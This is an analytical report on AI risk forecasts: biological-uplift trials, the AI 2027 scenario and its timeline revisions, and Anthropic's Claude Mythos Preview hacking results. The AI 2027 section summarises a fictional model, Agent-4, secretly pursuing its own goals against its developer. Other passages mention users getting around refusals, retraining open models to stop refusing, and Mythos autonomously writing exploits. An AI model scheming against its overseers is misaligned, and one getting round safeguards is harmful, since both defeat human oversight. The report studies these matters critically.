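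RAND announced that language models don't increase the risk of an attack by a non-state group. Walsh (2024), writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, thought this overstated the result because the teams had only written plans. The study also had only one team for each chatbot and scenario, so a single strong or weak team could easily hide a real effect.

OpenAI's own, larger trial recruited 50 biologists with PhDs and laboratory experience, and 50 people who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group could use only the internet, and the other half could also use GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Everyone answered questions on five stages of creating a biological threat, and experts graded the answers without knowing who had used AI. On a 10-point scale for accuracy, GPT-4 raised the biologists' average by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25. Part of this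 gap may be because the biologists used a special version that answered dangerous questions, while the students used the public version and lost time trying to get around its refusals.

None of these gains was statistically significant. Researchers usually call a difference significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time. A difference that misses this standard may still be real, because a small trial can reliably detect only large effects. OpenAI also used a stricter standard than usual, because making many comparisons raises the odds that some will look significant by chance. It noted that the gain in accuracy would have been significant if total accuracy had been its only test.

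OpenAI pointed out that the usual standard exists to stop scientists from announcing effects that aren't there. When the question is whether a model is dangerous, overlooking a real effect may be much worse.

### Novices in a laboratory

Both trials tested knowledge on paper. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps people do the physical work. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience worked alone in a laboratory on five tasks that imitate making a virus from its genetic sequence. A randomly chosen half had only the internet, and the rest could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with their safety classifiers (programs that block dangerous requests) switched off.

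Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). So few people finished that the comparison is very imprecise. The success rate with AI could plausibly be anywhere from roughly a quarter of the rate without it to 2.6 times that rate (the 95% confidence interval). If AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial with so few successes would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect.

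Some results suggested that AI helped. In cell culture, which means keeping human cells alive and growing, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance overall but was significant among people who attended nearly every session. The AI group also got further through 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. After the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any AI model.

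*Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, by Active Site, the organisation behind the trial, expresses "some confidence" that there was no large effect. Even this modest conclusion surprised people, because specialists and superforecasters (people with unusually good records of prediction) had expected 27% of the AI group and 12% of the others to finish the core tasks. A co-author of the trial, writing for METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported that several people had lowered their estimates of the risk somewhat.

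Those estimates don't rise in proportion to uplift. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters judged that if a future trial found a fivefold uplift, the chance of a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as high.

The trial may be weaker evidence than many readers thought that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the know-how that people acquire only by practice. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a reanalysis by RAND and the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, examined a task in which participants chose pieces of DNA on a computer and then assembled them by hand. Hong and colleagues had counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing correctly, and only 12 of them finished, which suggested that the manual work was the obstacle. But many of the 56 had also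 ordered wrong pieces, and their notebooks show that only 29 used the right pieces and the right method in their last attempt. The success rate for the manual part could therefore be as high as 41%, instead of 21%.

The models had often given bad advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the most damaging mistakes. The researchers think a new trial might find more uplift. They may be right, although the 29 people who chose correctly were probably more capable than the others, so better advice wouldn't necessarily bring everyone up to 41%. Their colleagues Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) go further in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, arguing from their own years in laboratories that the simplest routes to misuse need only basic skills and that inexperience is a poor defence.

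### Larger gains on a computer

AI helps much more when the whole task is on a screen. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems from eight sets of tests, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Those who could use several AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Almost 90% said the models' safeguards gave them little trouble.

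Novices with AI beat experts on three of the four question sets that both groups took. The experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so this doesn't show that the novices were as capable as the experts. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, which suggests that the novices' input lowered the scores. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 had already outscored 94% of expert virologists on questions about fixing failed experiments in their own specialities.

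*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a September review, also finds large uplift in digital work and uncertain uplift in lab work. It adds that people with some university training in biology may gain more than novices because they can ask precise questions and notice wrong answers, which would make novices the wrong group to focus on. But trials with experts are harder to run, and in February 2026 METR's author was still urging researchers to begin pilots.

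In *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*, Turner (2026) asks how far such measurements are from an estimate of real-world risk. They are still far from one, because no test score includes the chance that somebody wants to commit mass murder, obtains the materials and escapes notice for months.

### The argument over open models

Much of the early dispute was about open models, which anyone can download and run. Their developers can't see what people do with them, and users can retrain them to stop refusing harmful requests. In his testimony, Amodei mentioned them as one way attackers could get around careful companies. He also wanted the law to require safety tests before the release of any new model. Legislators later cited the biological risk in several bills.

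Defenders of open models thought the evidence was far too weak to justify restrictions. In 2023 no published study had compared AI with the internet, and the two trials of early 2024 found no significant uplift. OpenAI's researchers were surprised by how much dangerous material was already online, including step-by-step methods. Because biological attacks are still very rare, they suspected the main obstacle was access to laboratories or expertise. Critics could also point out that Anthropic sells access to closed models and would gain if the law held back free competitors.

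The usual reply, which is correct, is that testing present models cannot refute a warning about future ones. Mouton himself thought his results didn't rule out that later models would close the gap, and the models' progress on virology questions soon showed why this mattered. But the reply gives no reason to believe the warning, and people could use it forever to defend a warning that had no deadline. Amodei's warning had a deadline, after which test results would count as evidence for or against it.

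If a company finds out that a closed model is more dangerous than it thought, it can tighten the safeguards the next day, but nobody can recall an open model that thousands of people have downloaded. That is a good reason to test open models more carefully before release, though the weak evidence from 2023 didn't justify keeping models of that generation closed.

### Safeguards without proof

Anthropic and OpenAI had both promised to apply stronger safeguards to models that reached certain levels of ability, called capability thresholds. Anthropic's policy also requires the safeguards when the company hasn't yet established that a model is far enough below the threshold, so inconclusive tests can be enough to trigger them.

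In May 2025, two months before the earliest date in Amodei's warning, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under a set of protections called AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company had begun preparing them although its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, didn't need them. Anthropic wrote that it had "not yet determined" whether Opus 4 needed them but couldn't rule it out, according to TechRepublic's *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*. One factor was internal trials in which novices planned how to acquire a biological weapon and did notably better with Claude. Zhang and colleagues note that company trials of this kind had only about 8 to 10 participants.

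Under ASL-3, separate programs read users' questions and the model's answers, and block a narrow range of material about biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. Anthropic also added more than 100 security measures against theft of the model. One of these limits how fast data can leave the company's computers, so that a file as large as a model would take a long time to steal. Anthropic reserved the right to relax the protections if Opus 4 turned out not to need them.

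OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 for ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that could browse the web and carry out tasks. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) acknowledges that there was no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, which was the company's threshold, but treats the model as if it had crossed it. OpenAI then used almost the same wording for GPT-5. Fortune (2025) reported that an OpenAI employee said releasing ChatGPT agent without such safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible". OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* rejects waiting for a biological attack before deciding how much protection is enough.

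These precautions imposed little burden. They used some extra computing power and sometimes blocked legitimate questions, which is a nuisance for biologists, but developers still released the models. Under the cost-loss rule, even a small chance of preventing a mass-casualty attack would justify the precautions.

Waiting for proof would also have taken too long. The laboratory trial took four people more than a year to organise and run, and AI companies released four new leading models while it was under way. Hong and colleagues published their results in February 2026, nine months after Opus 4 came out. METR's author concludes that companies should build safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, partly because good safeguards improve with use and take months to develop.

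But neither decision is evidence that the warning was right. Both companies acted because they didn't know whether their models had reached the danger point. Anthropic had given the warning and was also judging its own model, so its use of ASL-3 doesn't independently confirm what Amodei told the Senate.

### Misuse and testing in 2026

By September 2026 Anthropic had more concrete cases to report. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and five of the cases are about biology. Scientists had used Claude for work on dangerous viruses or toxins that could also have helped a weapons programme. Anthropic banned accounts and strengthened its safeguards, according to Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*.

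Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, told Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, that nobody could tell from these cases whether the research had any link to a state weapons programme. All the pathogens already threatened public health, so scientists have ordinary reasons to study them. Some of the researchers had hidden their identity or location to reach Claude, but they may simply have wanted the best available tool and lived in a country where Anthropic doesn't offer it. They were also already trained, so they weren't the people Amodei had warned about.

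More worryingly, when Claude refused to help one group, the group took its request to another company's model with weaker safeguards. Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, praised Anthropic for catching the cases but noted that no US policy requires developers to test for such risks.

Developers have also begun to change the baseline against which they compare a new model. Before releasing its model Beam, the American company Reflection ran a small trial in which novices had five hours to plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus, without doing any laboratory work. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares people using Beam with people using Kimi K3, an existing Chinese model, rather than with people using only the internet. This is a sensible way to estimate how much one more release adds to the danger. But like OpenAI's comparisons between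 successive sizes of GPT-2, it can miss a large increase in danger that builds up over many small steps.

Scientists still disagree about how worried to be. *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (2026), an article in MIT Technology Review's Japanese edition, reports that quite a few consider the existing precautions sufficient.

### Right about knowledge, unproven about attackers

In July 2025, two years after Amodei made his claim, it wasn't yet true. The laboratory trial tested something very close to the claim, because it used that summer's best models with their main safeguards switched off. The models didn't fill in all the missing pieces. They got some of the computer work wrong, and participants who used them completed the core tasks no more often than those who didn't.

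By the three-year mark he was much closer to being right. The 2026 models have stopped making several of those mistakes, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that the best of them can accurately guide someone through recovering a live human virus from synthetic DNA. Models now seem able to supply most of the missing written knowledge. It is less clear whether this greatly widens the range of people who could carry out a large-scale attack. The trial's participants had a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of materials, which an attacker would have to obtain, and the best evidence on how novices perform in the laboratory is still about the models of mid-2025.

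People who took the warning as a forecast of actual attacks can fairly call it a false alarm so far, because no large-scale biological attack using AI has come to light. The companies' safeguards probably explain only a little of this, since anyone whom Claude or ChatGPT refused could use a less protected model. Such attacks were also very rare before AI, so a few years without one are weak evidence about the risk in either direction.

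How much a failed prediction should count against Amodei depends on what he meant by "substantial risk". The mid-2025 results would be embarrassing only if he meant a high probability, and even then less so now that Rodriguez and colleagues have read the notebooks.

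## AI 2027: a scenario with a date in its title

Amodei had warned of a danger two to three years away. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, put a single year in its title. It is a story, told almost month by month, in which an AI company automates its own research and loses control of what it builds. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, was the lead author. His co-authors were Eli Lifland, who ranked first on the all-time leaderboard of RAND's forecasting initiative; Thomas Larsen, who had founded the Center for AI Policy; Romeo Dean, a Harvard student; and Scott Alexander, who rewrote the others' material to make it more engaging. The AI Futures Project produced the scenario.

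### From coding agents to automated research

The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain. In mid-2025 the first AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves) can order a burrito but often bungle the job. Late that year OpenBrain trains Agent-1, which is especially good at helping with AI research. By early 2026 the company is making algorithmic progress, meaning better training methods, 50% faster than it would without AI. AI 2027 attributes about half of all AI progress to better algorithms and the rest to more computing power.

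Better AI then speeds up the research that produces the next AI. In January 2027 Agent-2 triples the pace of algorithmic progress. OpenBrain keeps the model secret, but Chinese spies steal it in February. In March OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, which writes code better than any human. The copies only quadruple the pace, because experiments still take computing time. By September Agent-4 is better at AI research than any person, and OpenBrain makes a year of algorithmic progress every week.

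Agent-4 also has its own goals and secretly works against OpenBrain. The company's safety researchers find suggestive evidence of this, somebody leaks their memo to the New York Times, and a committee of company and government representatives has to decide whether to stop using the model. AI 2027 has two endings. In one, OpenBrain races on and a superintelligence eventually destroys humanity. In the other, the company slows down and humans stay in control. AI 2027 doesn't recommend either as a plan.

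People who argue about the AI 2027 forecast often confuse its milestones, which differ a good deal in difficulty. The authors added two of the milestones after publication.

| Milestone | What the AI can do | Date in the scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | The coding work of the best human in AI research, but faster and cheaply enough to run many copies | March 2027 |
| Automated coder (added later, slightly easier) | Enough coding that a company would sooner lose its human software engineers than its AI | None |
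| Superhuman AI researcher | The same as a superhuman coder, but for all the intellectual work of AI research | August 2027 |
| Top-expert-dominating AI (added later) | Virtually every intellectual task, at least as well as the top human experts | None, but no later than December 2027 |
| Artificial superintelligence | Every intellectual task, much better than the best human | December 2027 |

When the authors write "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) in their later forecasts, they mean top-expert-dominating AI.

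### The essay from 2021

Kokotajlo had published a similar scenario, "What 2026 Looks Like", in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. It correctly predicted that models would reason step by step in writing, that developers would get better answers by using more computing power on each one, that the United States would restrict exports of AI chips, and that training a single model would cost $100 million. Few people had a comparable record, and the introduction to *AI 2027* cites his as a reason to take the new scenario seriously.

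The essay also got many things wrong, according to the same introduction. Propaganda was one of the essay's themes, and one author has acknowledged that AI propaganda "hasn't been as effective as feared", according to Second Thoughts, a blog about AI. That fits what researchers found after the 2024 elections.

The 2021 essay's success is only modest evidence that *AI 2027* will be right. Many people were making predictions in 2021, and some were bound to look prescient. *AI 2027* also attempts something harder. The 2021 essay mostly extended existing trends and predicted how society would react. *AI 2027* does the same for about the first two years of its story, then describes AI systems improving themselves, which has no precedent. Kokotajlo himself thought the new scenario was more speculative than the old one for this reason.

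### The likeliest year and the median

Suppose a forecaster gives some event a 10% chance of happening in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 10% in 2029, and spreads the remaining 45% over later years. The most likely year, which statisticians call the mode, is 2027. But the chance that the event will have happened is 30% by the end of 2027, 45% by the end of 2028 and 55% by the end of 2029. The median, the date by which the event has a 50% chance of having happened, is therefore in 2029. This forecaster can truthfully name 2027 as the most likely year while giving a 70% chance that the event won't have happened by the end of it.

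The median can also move later without any bad news. If the forecast event doesn't happen in 2026, the forecaster drops that year's 10% and divides the remaining probabilities by 0.9. The years 2027 to 2029 then account for exactly half of the total, so the median moves from the middle of 2029 to the end of that year. Somebody who watches only the median will think the forecaster has lost confidence.

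When *AI 2027* was published, the median AGI forecasts of two of its authors, Kokotajlo and Lifland, were 2028 and 2031, according to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026). In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander put the rest of the team's medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s but gave no individual figures. He suggested treating the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that events would probably go more slowly. When a sceptic later published *My AI Predictions for 2027*, a co-author of *AI 2027* replied that the whole team already agreed that AGI would probably come after 2027.

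Kokotajlo's median forecast was 2027 when the team started writing AI 2027, and it moved to 2028 shortly before they finished. Alexander explained that they kept 2027 in the title because it was still Kokotajlo's single most likely year "and because it would be annoying to change".

A long, detailed story is less likely to come true than any one of its parts. If ten events each have a 90% chance given the ones before, the chance that all ten happen is only about 35%. In AXRP's *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland said that vague claims are more often true, but that working through a specific possibility is valuable even if it is unlikely. *AI 2027* was useful partly because it made claims that people could check.

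The authors disclosed their uncertainty, but in places that most readers never reach. They called the scenario "our best guess" in its opening and gave their goal as "predictive accuracy". A box halfway through even describes the events of 2027 as "roughly our median guess". This seems to refer to how quickly AI would improve once that stage began, but readers could easily take it as a forecast of the date. One sympathetic reader predicted a backlash and wished that the authors had dealt with it somewhere more visible than a footnote. The authors added a paragraph on the mode and the median to the introduction on 22 November 2025, after the backlash had begun.

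### Later, then sooner

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
| July and August 2025 | AGI | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | AGI | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | AGI | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| January 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |

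The delays in 2025 were too large for the passage of time alone to explain. Lifland moved his median to 2033 in July partly because he and his colleagues had corrected their forecasting model after an outside critic found mistakes in it. Another reason was a METR experiment in which experienced programmers worked more slowly when they could use AI tools. Kokotajlo also thought overall progress had been slightly slower than he expected.

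In November Kokotajlo wrote on social media that "our timelines were longer than 2027 when we published" and were now a bit longer still. An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon replied "bro what". Transformer's *The worst (and funniest) AI takes of 2025* (2025) lists the exchange first. It also quotes Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, who wrote in the last weeks of the year that "timelines keep expanding". Marketing AI Institute's *Moving Back the Timeline for AGI. Here’s Why* names Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a prominent critic of the AI industry, among the sceptics who claimed victory.

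Krishnan's remark accurately described the previous nine months but was misleading about the previous seven years. In 2018, Kokotajlo's median forecast was around 2070, and in 2021, Lifland's was about 2060. Transformer made a similar point, citing AI policy researcher Helen Toner's observation that a "short" timeline used to mean decades. By the end of 2025, people who expected AGI in ten years could be seen as sceptics.

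The news reached the general press in January 2026, when the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that Kokotajlo had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom". The AI Futures Project responded on 27 January with a list of errors in such stories. Some journalists had implied that the authors were once confident about 2027, and others had compared the old mode with a new median, which exaggerates the change. Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved by about two and a half years, from 2028 to the end of 2030, but anyone who starts from the title year gets about three and a half. The authors conceded that they hadn't reported their old medians very prominently. That was the main problem, and a journalist on a deadline could hardly be expected to find them.

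Nine weeks later, the forecasts reversed direction. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their medians for AGI also moved about a year and a half earlier.

Much of this revision came from METR's measurements of time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of the coding tasks it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long they take a skilled person. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time from five and a half months to four. He also lowered the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At a steady doubling time of four months, that second change alone brings the date forward by about six months, so perhaps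 a third of his revision came from an impression rather than a measurement.

By August the group had two more ways to forecast when the automated coder would arrive, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and one based on AI companies' revenue. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo was struck that all his methods gave nearly the same date, and he became somewhat more confident. But he had chosen the inputs for each method himself, and the authors acknowledge that they may have unconsciously picked numbers that confirmed what they already believed. The August medians were only slightly earlier than the April ones.

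The November revision was much larger. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all now expect a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development substantially. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, gave only a 50% chance of it before 2029. Lifland and colleagues also put the chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 at 35 to 65%.

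A METR study of progress inside Anthropic did the most to change the minds of Lifland and colleagues. METR spent 11 weeks looking at internal data and interviewing staff, according to *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site ifeng. It estimated that since October 2025 the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast as before on an index that combines many tests (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the extra speed by October 2026. The extra speed is 0.9 times the old pace, and 80% of that is about 0.7, so Lifland and colleagues conclude that AI's contribution now makes progress about 1.7 times as fast as it used to be. They estimate that this is five months ahead of the scenario.

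This figure is less reliable than it looks, because METR itself called the 80% a guess and stressed its uncertainty. If AI accounted for only half of the extra speed, the result would be 1.45 instead of 1.7. METR's estimate of the overall acceleration also ranges from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on assumptions about how hard the tests are, and at 1.1 there is almost no acceleration for AI to explain. METR thinks that growth in computing power can't account for the change, but it left the detailed evidence out of the public version of its report, so outsiders have to take this on trust, as they did with GPT-2 and Amodei's testimony.

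Lifland and colleagues' own model had also made the new figure very unlikely. Kokotajlo's version, the most aggressive, put the probability of such an acceleration by November 2026 below 4%. Either the model or the measurement could have been wrong, and Lifland and colleagues mostly attributed the mismatch to the model. They published quickly because they thought the matter urgent, and warned that there might be errors. Their simpler methods, which extend recent trends in several ways, gave dates from July 2027 to the middle of 2028, so "likely in 2027" is a fair summary but not a cautious one.

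### How the authors graded themselves

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, compared the first nine months of their scenario with what had happened. For each number they had predicted, they calculated how fast events were moving compared with the scenario. Overall, the actual pace was about 65% of the predicted one.

Lifland and Kokotajlo grouped the 15 numbers by subject before combining them, so that computing power wouldn't dominate. Seven of the numbers were about computing power, which had grown mostly as predicted. If every number counts equally, the average pace is 75% and the median 84%, both more favorable than the figure they chose.

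| Prediction | In the scenario | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annual rate of revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion (OpenAI) |
| Date when the leading company is worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's advantage over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

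The first forecast in the table was the furthest off. The best score started at 72%, so models made less than a fifth of the predicted gain. Participants in a separate survey were also too optimistic about this test. They expected 88% by the end of 2025, and the best model reached 81%.

The time horizon of coding models was harder to grade because AI 2027 had mistakenly published a graph that didn't match its own forecasting model. Progress was at 66% of the pace on that graph, but at 104% of the pace on a typical path from the model. Both comparisons are fair, though only the first shows progress behind schedule.

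Most of the descriptions held up, including the unreliable personal assistants and the coding agents that took on larger jobs. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) concedes that some of these were easy. For instance, companies were already training models to follow a written list of principles when the scenario came out. One possible miss came when Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, called itself "MechaHitler". *AI 2027* had predicted no more incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024 unless users provoked them, and it's unclear how far users provoked this one.

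The most serious criticism concerned how much AI was speeding up AI research. A critic quoted on Second Thoughts pointed out that, by the authors' own estimate, this speed-up was only 17% of what AI 2027 had predicted, and that the overall figure of 65% mostly reflected measures like test scores and data centres. The whole plot depends on the speed-up, so the critic was right to single it out. The authors say they had overestimated the speed-up at the start of the story, and so measured later progress from the wrong baseline. One of them also replied that AI companies' revenue had since passed the prediction, which is good evidence that the models are useful but little evidence of how much they speed up research.

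By August 2026 the forecasters put the overall pace at 70 to 90% of the scenario's. The section on early 2026, "Coding Automation", had been accurate, but the next one, "China Wakes Up", had not. In it, the Chinese government merges its AI companies' research and gives the combined group almost half of the country's AI computing power. The forecasters saw no sign of this, although they still thought it roughly right that Chinese models were about six months behind. The scenario's fictional company, OpenBrain, also had better security than the real companies. The largest numerical error was about how much the public would care about AI. The survey the forecasters had chosen showed no change, and they wondered whether it was a bad measure, since AI seemed to them much more prominent than a year before. They may be right, but forecasters who choose a measure in advance should accept a bad result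 on it.

FutureSearch, a forecasting company, separately checked the scenario in April 2026. Its forecasters had contributed to the original timelines research, so it wasn't a complete outsider. They had been the most conservative contributors, with a median of 2032 for a superhuman coder. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) moved that median a year earlier, to 2031. The company was impressed by several parallels with the scenario. The Pentagon had signed contracts with AI companies, and Anthropic had built a model that became a skilled hacker as a by-product of learning to code, then withheld it from the public. FutureSearch also noted that China had played almost no part.

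Lists of parallels are weak evidence, because a long story offers hundreds of details to match and nobody counts the ones that fail. FutureSearch acknowledged that it couldn't measure how many details were right. Some of its matches are also loose. It paraphrases lines from the scenario or places them in the wrong month, and the quarrel it describes between Anthropic and the Pentagon is nearly the opposite of the cosy partnership in the story. FutureSearch's one-year revision is probably a better guide than the list to how much the evidence had changed its view.

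### Forecasts that keep changing

If a forecaster can always move the date, it may seem that no outcome could count against the forecast. A reader who saw Kokotajlo's median move from 2027 to 2030 in a year could reasonably suspect that by 2030 it would have moved to 2033.

The usual answer is that forecasters should change their minds when the evidence changes, and that one who never did would be much less useful. This is a good answer as long as the old forecasts stay on the record. The AI Futures Project has published its past medians going back to 2018, including embarrassing ones, so anyone can still score the April 2025 forecast, whatever the authors have said since.

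The direction of the revisions also matters, because if forecasters use all the evidence they have, nobody should be able to predict whether their next change will make an event seem more or less likely. A date that moves one year later every year fails this test badly. AI 2027's forecasters moved their dates later in 2025 and earlier in 2026, so they don't seem to be defending a fixed prediction. From 2018 to 2022, though, Kokotajlo's median either stayed the same or moved earlier, which could mean that he was slow to take in the evidence or that AI kept surprising him.

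One change the authors made in August 2026 is harder to defend. Until then they hadn't made clear whether they were predicting what would actually happen or what would happen if nobody slowed AI down, and they hadn't all been assuming the same thing. They chose the second. This keeps an averted harm from counting as a mistake, but it also lets the authors excuse a wrong forecast by pointing to a slowdown. If companies slow down a little in 2027 and no superhuman AI researcher appears, the authors and their critics will argue about whether the slowdown was "substantial". The authors could settle this now by saying how large a delay would count.

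Frequent revisions also show how little anyone knows about when AGI will arrive. Within 20 months, Lifland went from a median of 2031 to 2035, and then to roughly even odds of AGI before 2028. Each change may have been reasonable, but a government that had tied its plans to any one of these dates would have had to rewrite them several times. It would do better to prepare for the whole range of dates.

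### What "premature" was worth

When critics called AI 2027 premature in late 2025, its first big milestone, a superhuman coder, was still more than a year away, so the absence of one was almost no evidence against the forecast. The critics did have some evidence, because the scenario's authors had moved their medians back and progress was slower than in the story. That was a good reason to expect the events a year or two later than the title suggested, but not to stop worrying about them. Any country that needs several years to prepare should start at about the same time whether the median is 2028 or 2030.

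The verdict held for about four months as a prediction that the dates would keep moving later. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, finds that most forecasters had expected less progress than occurred in the following months. By December 2026, the AI 2027 authors thought a superhuman AI researcher was more likely than not to arrive in 2027, which they had not thought when they chose the title.

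They could still be wrong, and they now have more to lose. Under their original forecast, if 2027 had passed quietly, they could have pointed to medians of 2028 and 2031. If it passes quietly now, without a deliberate slowdown, all of them will have been wrong about something they called likely. Their sceptical critic took a comparable risk in *My AI Predictions for 2027* by predicting that AI would still not be meaningfully improving itself at the end of that year. If METR's estimate is even roughly right, that prediction already looks doubtful.

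*AI 2027* warns that companies will build a superhuman AI researcher before they can control it, and that humanity may lose everything as a result. Building such a system would not be a harm in itself, and Astral Codex Ten put the earliest date for a misaligned AI to move against people at 2030. *AI 2027* could therefore be right about the year in its title but wrong about the danger, and it would take several more years to find out.

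## Claude Mythos Preview in 2026: a model withheld for its hacking ability

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic warned about a model it had already built, whereas *AI 2027* had made forecasts about systems that did not yet exist. In *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company announced that Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose language model, could "surpass all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Anthropic did not plan to release the model generally. It would instead give selected organisations access so that they could repair important software before other developers built models with similar skills.

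### The April announcement

Anthropic claimed that Mythos Preview was exceptionally good at finding vulnerabilities, which are flaws in a program that an attacker could use, and at writing exploits, which are working ways to use them. The model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities that the software's developers didn't know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It had found nearly all of them without human guidance. One had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

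The exploits worried Anthropic more. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) calls them one of the main reasons for the restricted release. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a test on flaws that the Firefox browser's developers had already fixed. Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's next-best model, had produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits. Anthropic engineers with no security training had also asked Mythos Preview for an exploit in the evening and found a finished one the next morning.

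Anthropic had not trained the model specifically to hack. Carlini and colleagues attribute the skill to general improvements in coding and reasoning. If they are right, every company that tries to make its models better at coding will eventually make them better at hacking too. Anthropic therefore expected that "it will not be long" before such abilities spread, possibly to people who wouldn't use them safely, with consequences that "could be severe". It gave no probability or date. Carlini and colleagues thought defenders would benefit more in the long run, but attackers might have the advantage first.

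Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave access to Claude Mythos Preview to eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. It promised up to $100 million in credits for using the model and donated $4 million to groups that support open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse. The credits cost Anthropic less than their stated value, because it sets their price, but the company also gave up general sales of its best model.

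Anthropic offered much better evidence than OpenAI, which had listed possible misuses of GPT-2 and published samples of its writing. Anthropic described specific flaws that developers had since repaired, so any competent programmer could look them up and judge how serious they had been. Some were less serious than they sounded. Carlini and colleagues themselves say that one of the showcase examples, a 16-year-old flaw in the video program FFmpeg, isn't critical and would be hard to exploit.

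More than 99% of the flaws were still unrepaired in April, and describing them would have helped attackers. For some of them, Anthropic published a hash, a short code computed from the description that doesn't reveal its contents but would change if anyone altered a word. When Anthropic later publishes the full description, readers can check that the company already had it in April. Nobody could use the hashes in April to check whether the flaws were real, and Carlini and colleagues acknowledged that some of their claims were hard to verify. They also reported that security contractors had checked 198 of the model's findings and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of cases.

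Withholding the model also made more sense than it had for GPT-2, because Anthropic could report software flaws to developers, who could fix them. A delay could therefore prevent some harm instead of only postponing it, if the developers worked fast enough.

### Tests by the AI Security Institute

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published its own results the same month in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. In one kind of exercise, a model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden "flag". Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of the expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

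AISI also tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks. One, "The Last Ones", imitates a company's network. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in 3 of its 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps across all 10. Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16 steps and never finished.

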